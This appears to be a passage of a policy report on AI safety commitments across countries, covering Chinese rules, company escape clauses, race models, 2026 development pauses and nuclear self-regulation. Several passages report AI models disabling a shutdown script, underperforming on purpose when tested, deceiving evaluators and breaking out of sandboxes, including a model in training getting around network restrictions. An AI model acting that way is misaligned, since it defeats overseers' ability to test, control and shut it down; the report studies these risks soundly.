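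Of the fourteen developers compared at the start of this report, ten had signed at Seoul. If Volcano Engine's signature counts for ByteDance, thirteen had signed either the Seoul or the Chinese commitments. The exception is Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, which was not among the first signatories of the Chinese commitments.

The companies made six promises:

1. to have a safety team with a named leader, manage risk throughout development and use, set "realistic" risk baselines, and take appropriate precautions with open-source releases
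2. to have experts attack and probe each model before they release or update it
3. to protect training data from tampering and users' data from leaks
4. to monitor the hardware and software that run their models, and test them for security flaws
5. to tell the public what a model can do, where its limits lie and what risks it poses
6. to do research on frontier safety, including on agents and robots that might become uncontrollable

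Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, compared this text with the Seoul commitments. Singer found the same core of red-teaming, transparency and safety organisation, sometimes in identical language, and concluded that Seoul had probably inspired the Chinese version. The Chinese companies promised more about data and infrastructure, and made a specific promise about open-source models, which is very important because Chinese developers publish the weights of so many models.

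The gap concerns red lines, which the Seoul companies promised to set for themselves. The Chinese companies promised only "baselines", and their text does not commit them to withhold a model that falls short. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

The overlap on testing may also be smaller than Singer's comparison implies. He describes the red-teaming in both texts as a search for severe threats, but the testing in the Chinese text focuses on a large model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could do all of that testing without checking whether the model helps people make weapons.

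China's voluntary commitments may be more likely than Western ones to become law. The industry ministry guides the alliance and oversees CAICT, the institute that announced the commitments. Singer points out that the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020, including an earlier industry pledge, laid the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

In July 2025, a group of Chinese institutions reissued the promises as CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The new version added a seventh promise, on international cooperation. It also rewrote the sixth to cover the misuse of AI in frontier fields and high-risk situations, but dropped the mention of uncontrollable agents. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports only marginally more emphasis on frontier risks. The published text lists no companies, so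 it is unclear who has accepted the changes.

### What the companies publish

CAICT said in 2025 that it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the commitments into practice. It tests models and has found serious risks in some Chinese ones, but it anonymises most of the results it reports, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell which models are unsafe.

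Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese firms had reported the results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV. The other five may have run tests and kept the results private, and a firm that published one narrow test counts the same as one that published a thorough set. Even so, this is a poor result for an industry whose main developers had promised openness about risk.

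Concordia AI partly fills the gap by testing models itself. Its *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that in the first quarter of 2026 safeguards against misuse improved but safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The fullest Chinese account of severe risks, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has no legal force. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released it on 14 September 2026 under CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). When the committee discussed loss of control in the first version, in 2024, it said it could not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The third version cites things that models have reportedly already done.

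The preface warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which models help improve themselves, and that people might be unable to predict or control its speed and direction. The committee lists risks inherent in models, including gaining access to systems without permission, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to raise their scores.

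TC260 also acknowledges that users may remove or weaken an open-weight model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. It criticises closed models as well, because outsiders can hardly audit their safety rules.

TC260's list of dangers goes well beyond those in the Seoul commitments. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary, finds that the list includes all the catastrophic risks that worry Americans, as well as threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. TC260 also includes other countries' export controls, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software.

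Zhao told The Indian Express that, under the framework, developers are meant to validate safety during training, before the launch rules apply. But the framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law, and it gives independent evaluators no legal right to observe a model in training. It may matter more later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the previous version, though not binding, could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

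### How strict China is, and about what

There is a good case that Chinese regulation is stricter than American regulation. A Chinese company generally needs approval before it launches a public model, and regulators may examine how it trained the model. American companies face no such general requirement, and the White House Accord is voluntary. Amodei has proposed putting independent evaluators inside laboratories during training, which would go further than China's rules, but Zhao stresses that this is a proposal, not American law.

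There is an equally good case that China's strictness mostly concerns content and social stability. Preventing a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen Square does not protect anyone from a cyberattack. A week after Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 to customers, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If Moonshot completed the usual assessment, that assessment did not fix the problem.

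These two views are compatible because they concern different dangers. For catastrophic risk, the comparison may even favour the United States. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a California law imposes duties concerning "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law applies even to developers that have not signed any voluntary commitment.

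Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing puts equal emphasis on AI development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). TC260 also gives them equal weight, but in the same sentence it calls innovation the first priority. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise judged that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about safety while putting innovation and economic growth first.

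Analysts give different reasons for this order. Tse says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. Chan thinks that Chinese companies, which have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, see runaway self-improvement as distant, and that policymakers seem to agree. In an earlier report, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority that deserved long-term monitoring.

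That ranking may be out of date. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems. Later that month, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. From Beijing's perspective, the careless outside developers are American, and officials who fear an attack on their own networks have a reason to guard against hacking and runaway agents whatever they think of the Seoul commitments. They have less reason to worry about harm abroad from Chinese model weights.

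### Outside developers in other countries

Which developers count as outside depends on the standard. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and G42 in the United Arab Emirates all signed the commitments at Seoul, but none has signed the White House Accord.

Mistral is the most awkward case because it ranked last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), despite working under the EU's AI Act and having signed the European code in full. xAI and DeepSeek also received failing grades, so the three failing companies came from three different regions. The institute campaigns for stronger safeguards, and its grades depend partly on transparency, so a company that publishes little may have better safety practices than its grade suggests. Schwab and colleagues add that Mistral's and Cohere's models fall below California's computing threshold, which makes them less worrying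 than a poor grade alone would suggest.

G42 has a published safety policy but little law behind it. It is included, with Cohere and South Korea's Naver, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older list of twelve developers that had published such policies. The list doesn't include Mistral or any Chinese developer, even the three that had promised at Seoul to publish a policy. A company can be missing from the list and still be subject to demanding law.

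Binding duties on developers are rare. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires a developer to evaluate its models. Most binding duties fall on businesses that use or sell AI.

### A test for equivalence

A fair test of whether an outside developer's duties match a commitment asks four things:

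1. Do they cover the same risks? A duty to prevent political deepfakes cannot stand in for a duty to prevent help with bioweapons.
2. Do they apply at the same stage? A check before public launch comes too late for an accident in training.
3. Do they produce the same evidence? Outsiders need to see comparable results, or at least know that a competent evaluator has.
4. Does failure have the same consequence? If a model fails, someone must have to fix it or hold it back.

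The Seoul commitments are a modest benchmark. They cover severe risks, apply before release and "as appropriate" during training, and require a published framework. They also include a promise to stop, but no court enforces it. The table compares China's rules with these commitments.

| Chinese rule | Risks | Stage | Evidence | Consequence of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch rules | Mostly different | Before public launch, possibly not before publishing weights | Regulators can inspect data and algorithms, but need not see weapons tests | Stronger, since the government can block a launch |
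| Industry commitments | Partly the same | The same on paper | Disclosure promised, but only five of ten leading firms reported results | Weaker, with no promise to stop |
| Framework 3.0 | The same and more | The same, including training | None required | None |
| Draft export controls | Hacking, escape and self-replication | Before export, not during development | Not yet clear | Stronger, if China adopts and enforces the ban |

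None of the four meets all the criteria, and together they still leave gaps. Framework 3.0 covers the right risks but is not enforceable, and the enforceable launch rules mostly cover other risks, so a company subject to both still has no enforceable duty to test whether its models could help with biological weapons. China could close much of this gap fairly easily by adding the risks in Framework 3.0 to the tests it already makes companies pass. Its rules for public services would then be stronger than the Seoul promises, though its rules for published weights might not be.

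The answer can also differ between two models from the same company. When Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, it had signed neither set of commitments, the launch rules probably did not cover the weights, and the export controls had not been drafted. Premise 3 was therefore true of that release. If China adopts and enforces the ban, the premise will be false for hacking by a future Moonshot model but still true for biological weapons.

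## What outside competition does to the signatories' promises

Outside developers not bound by an equivalent rule can avoid burdens that the signatories must bear. According to premise 4, this eventually defeats a regional standard, because outside developers stay careless and the signatories relax their own precautions to keep up. That can happen only if restraint burdens the signatories heavily and their promises allow them to back down.

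### Leakage

Leakage is business or risky activity that shifts to developers not bound by a commitment because the signatories restrain themselves. The term comes from climate policy. If one country taxes carbon, a steelworks may move abroad and emit as much as before. Growth among outside developers that would have happened anyway is not leakage. If DeepSeek would have won a customer whatever its American rivals did, that gain reduces the commitment's coverage but does not count as leakage.

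Customers are the easiest thing for a signatory to lose. Some leave because a model comes out late, and others because its safeguards interfere with legitimate work. Moonshot's complaint about GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals was partly an advertisement to customers frustrated by safeguards.

Investors may also prefer a company that moves faster. Anthropic warned them of this in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, the prospectus said that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, so the warning does not show that any investor has left.

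Researchers who want to train the largest models as soon as possible may move to a developer that lets them. A company that falls behind can also lose influence over what other companies regard as normal practice. Amodei argues that a leading company is better able to get others to improve their practices, though he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

All these flows can also reverse, since careful practice can attract recruits and customers. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% the day it announced a delay to its next model. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

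How much damage leakage does depends on where the activity goes. Suppose that signatories give up some risky activity, that a share *λ* of it moves to outside developers, and that each unit is *r* times as dangerous there. The fraction of the intended risk reduction that survives is

1 − *λr*.

If 40% of the activity moves elsewhere and is twice as dangerous there, only 20% of the standard's benefit remains. If more than half moves, the standard makes things worse.

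Much of the lost business probably goes to other signatories, however. When OpenAI holds back a model, the closest substitutes come from Anthropic and Google, which both signed the same commitments at Seoul and the White House. OpenAI loses revenue, but the share of the market covered by the commitments hardly changes. Customers who care mainly about price, or who want to run a model themselves, are more likely to go to a Chinese developer. Estimating the size of each group would require sales data that the companies keep private.

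### Agreements that nobody enforces

The economist Scott Barrett studied a similar problem in environmental treaties. No world government can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, so in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) he asked which agreements would last anyway. An agreement is stable in this sense if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

In the simplest version, each of *n* developers can act safely at a cost *c*. Each one that does so gives every developer, including itself, a benefit *b*. If *b* is less than *c*, no developer acts safely alone, even though all of them would be better off if they all did.

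Now let *k* developers sign an agreement and decide together whether to act. Each signatory then gains *kb* − *c*, so the group acts only if *kb* ≥ *c*. The stable group is the smallest *k* that meets this condition. With seven developers, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 7, that means three signatories:

| Signatories | Gain for each signatory | Gain for each outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0, because the group does not act | 0 |
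| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 7 | 14 | No outsiders |

None of the three signatories wants to leave, because the other two would then each lose 1 by carrying on (6 − 7 = −1). They would stop, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 2. No outsider wants to join either, because a fourth signatory would gain 5 and an outsider already gains 9.

If all seven developers signed, each would get 14. But a developer that left would get 18, because the other six would still find it worthwhile to act. A signatory would also do better by leaving a group of six, five or four, so the agreement shrinks back to three.

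The signatories are better off than with no agreement, although the outsiders do much better than they do, which is the usual complaint about a regional standard. The seven developers together gain 42, compared with 98 if all of them signed and nothing if none did.

Leakage changes this. Suppose that while the group acts, each signatory also loses 1 for every outsider, because that outsider takes some of its business. Three signatories face four outsiders, so each now gets 9 − 7 − 4 = −2, and they give up. Four signatories face only three outsiders and get 12 − 7 − 3 = 2 each. The smallest workable group is therefore four. If the loss per outsider is *ℓ*, the group needs

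*k* ≥ (*c* + *nℓ*) / (*b* + *ℓ*).

With a loss of 2 per outsider the group needs five members, and with a loss of 5 it needs six.

If exactly three of the seven developers are in one region, they can sustain a standard by themselves when there is no leakage. With leakage, a standard needs at least four members, so they need at least one developer from elsewhere. Leakage therefore makes a standard harder to start, but a standard that does start covers more developers. This is one reason some treaties take effect only once enough countries have joined.

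The game assumes that all developers are equal, whereas a very large one might gain enough from its own caution to act alone. It also assumes that each developer decides only once, so nobody can build a reputation or retaliate later, and that nobody can refuse to trade with an outsider or pay it to join.

The game also assumes that each developer's caution adds the same amount to everyone's safety. This assumption fits accidents with autonomous systems better than misuse of open-weight models, where the least careful developer matters most. If the benefit appeared only when all seven developers acted safely, a developer that left would lose the benefit along with everyone else, so an agreement among all seven could be stable. The difficulty would then be getting all seven to sign at once.

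### Models of AI races

Barrett's game has no prize for finishing first. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adds one. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e*, called enmity, measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

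If all the teams know one another's capabilities, a leader that is ahead by *Δ* can maintain a safety level of at most *Δ*/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would do better to cut its own safety and win. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is only 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

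More competitors usually mean a smaller lead. If the capabilities of *n* teams fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is 1/(*n* + 1). With full enmity, the average chance of disaster is then 67% for two teams and 88% for seven. Each additional capable developer therefore tends to make the leader less careful, even if the newcomer never wins. However, extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and differences in capability matter a great deal.

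Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. This finding is relevant to OpenAI's complaint, reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI has also decided to publish a measure of its models' progress. In the race model, publishing progress could make rivals cut corners if it showed that the race was close. Publishing evidence of precautions might instead reassure them.

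Neither of these models includes a penalty for developers that break a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents one that does. Two developers race over many rounds. Taking precautions costs money and time, and in the main examples a developer that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast. The winner gets a large prize, but a winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

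With that speed advantage, the two developers do better as a pair by being careful if the chance of disaster is above 33%. Competition keeps them careless until that chance reaches 78%. Between 33% and 78%, each developer has a reason to race, although both would prefer that neither did.

In Han and colleagues' model, two developers can agree to take precautions before they race, but the agreement counts only if both accept it. If a developer accepts and then cheats, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. The other developer also loses some speed when it punishes a cheat. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Under conditions where developers race even though it is against their shared interest, the option to commit reduced careless behaviour,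 especially when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher a lot. If the punishment was too weak, signing and then cheating became more common.

Han and colleagues' model supports voluntary commitments in general, but gives less support to regional ones. In its main version, developers that keep their promises to each other drop their precautions when a rival refuses to sign, and the agreement allows this. Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a variant where those developers stay careful regardless, so their overall result does not depend on this assumption. But the model relies on a penalty for cheating, and real commitments carry no legal penalty. It also assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, which leaves out the cross-border harm that signatories' countries fear.

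Penalties deter unsafe work only if someone is likely to detect it. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) added private regulators to the same kind of race and found that companies' behaviour depended heavily on how likely the regulators were to detect unsafe work. It assumed that a government could make every company submit to one of these regulators. A government in the signatories' region can require this of companies at home, but generally not of a laboratory in Beijing.

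### Escape clauses

Some companies have written an escape clause into their own policies. This clause lets a signatory relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones.

The clearest example is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that the company uses to manage severe risks. It defines these as risks of killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or of causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In the version of 15 April 2025, OpenAI allows itself to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then lower its safeguards only if it:

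- judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up this claim

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it came out. The clause's conditions are stricter than they appear in a short quotation, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

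A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. OpenAI's internal safety group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework does not require a public announcement each time this affects the decision.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rewrite could keep, tighten or drop the clause.

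Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had earlier promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Unlike OpenAI's clause, which depends on how careful a rival is, Anthropic's depends on how close the rival is, so even a very careful competitor could release Anthropic from its obligation to pause.

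Google DeepMind and Meta included related terms in policies they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that some protections do society little good unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Meta's Frontier AI Framework reserved its highest risk level, at which development stops, for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome, so a model would not reach that level if another available model could already do the same.

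There are good arguments for such terms. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a signatory's safeguards protect people less than they did. A company may also promise more if it knows it can adapt, and announcing a change is better than quietly breaking a promise. Conditional promises can also hold an agreement together. In Barrett's game, the three signatories stay because each knows the other two would stop if it left.

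That threat puts little pressure on an outside developer, though. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards in response to a Moonshot model, the people those safeguards protect would bear the loss, and Moonshot would lose little.

### How one release can lower several companies' safeguards

Outside competition could weaken four companies' promises without any of them breaking its policy. If an outside developer published the weights of a model that could attack well-defended computer networks by itself, with safeguards that were easy to remove, OpenAI could invoke its escape clause for hacking. Under the terms described above, Meta could conclude that its own model no longer enables anything unique, and Google DeepMind could decide that protections the outsider has rejected are no longer worth adopting alone. If the release also showed that the outsider had nearly caught up, Anthropic would have lost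 the lead that its promise to pause depends on.

The companies could then react to each other. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards, Google DeepMind would have another example of a developer with weaker protection. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the careless developer, but if that developer's model has removable safeguards, OpenAI could keep its promise with very little protection.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent much of this, but how well it works depends on what counts as a meaningful increase. Suppose 10 of every 100 would-be attackers succeed without AI, 60 succeed with the outside model, and 65 succeed if they can also use a less protected OpenAI model. Relaxing the safeguards would have added up to 55 successful attacks before the outside release, but adds 5 after it. OpenAI could honestly call this a small increase, and another company could say the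 same about the 5 attacks added by relaxing its own safeguards.

OpenAI's clause covers only rival models with High or Critical abilities, and only the type of danger in which they have them, so an ordinary open-weight release would not trigger it. For hacking, High includes automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Kimi K3, which testers considered a threat to weakly defended systems, probably fell short of that level. The open-weight Zhipu model that reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building attack tools in the autumn is more likely to have reached it.

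The clauses also refer to other developers or competitors in general, whether or not they have signed. Anthropic's closest rivals are OpenAI and Google, which have signed much the same commitments. A signatory could therefore lose its reason to be careful because of another signatory, even if DeepSeek signed too.

### Weakened promises to pause

By July 2026, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

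The seven reviewers worked mostly from public policies, research and company disclosures, along with answers to a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. But it is easier to check whether a company has removed a promise from a published policy than to check most of what an index like this measures.

All four companies had also made the Seoul promise to stop. The finding fits premise 4, since they weakened their promises while rivals were getting stronger, but it does not establish the cause. A company might also change a threshold because the old one was badly written, or because a model has crossed it and the company wants to sell that model. One test of this is OpenAI's framework, which called for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. *Path to Astra*,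 published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model, based on its hacking ability. OpenAI had paused many Astra projects in August until they met a tougher security standard, but it began releasing the model in September. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether "halt further development" meant all work on the model or only work that was not yet secure.

Companies can also do less than they promised without changing the text of the promise. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access that employees have. The blogger thezvi writes that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. If so, competition weakened the commitment within a few months, and the companies have as much reason to keep those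 secrets from American rivals as from Chinese ones.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

The best evidence against premise 4 is that the same companies slowed themselves down several times in 2026, when no law required it.

| Company | What it held back | When | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | From February 2026 | About four months |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release | August 2026 | Two weeks |
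| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 2026 | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From September 2026 | No date given |
| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | From November 2026 | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Announced November 2026 | 14 days per model |

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 20 September, a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report of the company's account. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's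 latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month after its researchers raised safety concerns.

These decisions show that competitive pressure does not always prevail. OpenAI said that the September stop came at a "real competitive cost". It did not use its escape clause to justify continuing, though the clause would have been hard to apply to a model that no outside developer had matched.

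But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and stricter laws. Repairing the faulty training system shows that OpenAI will accept a loss, but not that it would do so to prevent a harm that fell entirely on other people.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence on this point. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits human values and intentions. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property from theft, so even this delay was partly in its own interest.

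Outsiders cannot easily check the delay, however. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training or will see training begin. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something, but it is the only source for the dates.

The 14-day wait is even harder to verify. During the wait, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, but work on alignment, security and safety can continue. Anthropic decides which research belongs in which category. Judging by Bova and colleagues' model, a rule will do little to deter cheating or reassure a rival if outsiders cannot tell when it is broken.

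### Who can afford to slow down

Two of the strongest developers made all the pauses in the table, and the longest pause of known length lasted about four months. This is what one would expect from the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, since only the leader has a lead to give up for safety. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

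The shorter delays only slightly reduce American companies' lead over Chinese developers. If that lead is six months and half of the Chinese developers' progress depends on the American companies, a six-week halt shortens it by about three weeks. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic postponed one training run and kept working and selling. It released two new models on 9 November, three weeks before announcing the delay.

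Lasting precautions can delay a company less than repeated halts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of its computing power. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, as estimated earlier, that overhead would set OpenAI back by about one month. The delay would not grow as long as the overhead stayed at 20%, whereas a company that stopped for a month every year would fall another month behind each time.

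A six-week delay looks riskier for companies behind the leaders, such as xAI or Mistral. They have no lead to give up and might permanently lose customers or investors. Tencent and Moonshot held back their new models' hacking abilities in the autumn, but this was hardly unilateral restraint, because the proposed Chinese export ban would apply to their domestic rivals too.

The leading companies doubt that they could slow down alone for long. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to control the pace of development. Axios reports that the employees, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down by itself. In Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI calls for shared standards so that cautious developers are not "at a competitive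 disadvantage". Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible, partly because he fears authoritarian rivals. These statements also serve the companies' interests, because a rule that slows everyone preserves their lead.

thezvi thinks that the American lead over China is larger than Amodei allows, and that the danger of China catching up is a weaker objection to slowing down than he suggests. The events of 2026 do not settle this, because nobody tried a halt long enough to use up the lead. They do show that leaders can afford monitoring, tests and interruptions of a few weeks despite competition from outside. A much longer halt, or restraint by a company that is already behind, remains untested. The better test of premise 4 would come if an outside developer drew level with OpenAI or Anthropic while one of them was holding back a model.

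## Voluntary standards in nuclear power and DNA synthesis

Voluntary AI commitments are only a few years old, so they provide little evidence of how a standard fares over decades when some companies don't adopt it. Nuclear power and DNA synthesis have longer records. Companies in both industries wrote their own safety standards, and a failure at one company could hurt the rest of its industry. Nuclear operators mainly feared losing the public's trust, while DNA companies want to keep their products away from people planning a biological attack.

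### American operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged confidence in every American plant. According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, a presidential commission under John Kemeny recommended changes to the federal regulator, the operators, staff training and emergency planning. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it.

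INPO's main tool is peer review. A team that includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies visits a plant for about two weeks. The team watches the staff at work, inspects equipment, reads records and interviews people, then compares what it finds with written standards. It tells the plant's managers what is wrong, the managers explain how they will fix it, and a later team checks whether they did. INPO also gives each plant a score from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the reports and scores from the public, which makes staff more willing to talk openly.

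The scores matter partly because INPO presents them to chief executives at a private yearly meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to sit among colleagues who know about it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that NEIL, an insurer the operators jointly own, also uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. If peer pressure fails, the federal regulator can revoke a plant's licence. Some scholars argue that the system lasts only because operators expect stricter regulation if it breaks down.

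The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure does need this support. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator shut it down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the two top executives left within months.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes in detail how American plants became safer after 1979 and credits much of the change to this self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' shared position, in which a serious accident at one company might turn voters and regulators against all of them, including those that had done everything right. A careful operator therefore had a selfish reason to care how the least careful one ran a plant, and to spend its own engineers' time on improving it.

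It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The regulator tightened its own rules over the same years, and because every operator joined INPO, there were no non-members to compare them with.

### Chernobyl and the worldwide association

INPO covered every American operator but had no influence over Soviet ones. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Some British farmers faced restrictions on selling sheep until 2012.

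The Chernobyl accident "ended any illusions" that nuclear operators could work only within their own companies or countries, according to *our history* by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The industry founded WANO in Moscow on 15 May 1989, before the Cold War had ended. WANO copied many of its programmes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. A WANO team carried out the first international peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary, six years after the accident.

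The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) now links all 115 operators of nuclear power plants, in 34 countries, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. Its members include American, Russian and Chinese operators, and it has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. No AI commitment has nearly as complete international coverage.

Complete membership was possible partly because operators gave up little by joining. Most sell electricity only at home or to neighbouring countries, so they do not lose customers to a foreign plant by helping it run more safely. WANO also required less of its members than INPO did. No single insurer or regulator backed its reviews, and in its early years WANO reviewed a plant only if the operator invited it to.

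### What accidents did to other countries' industries

The American Academy of Arts & Sciences argues that a serious nuclear event anywhere would affect the prospects for nuclear power everywhere, which is the international form of the hostage argument. The evidence for this is good but uneven.

After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, while France kept building reactors. By 1990 Italy had closed all its plants, though none had had a comparable accident.

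The same thing happened after March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Germany closed eight of its reactors within months and the last three in 2023. Switzerland decided not to replace its reactors at the end of their lives. China suspended approvals for new plants but resumed them the following year. Blandford and May observe in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* that nuclear power continued to expand worldwide and that many developing countries planned rapid growth.

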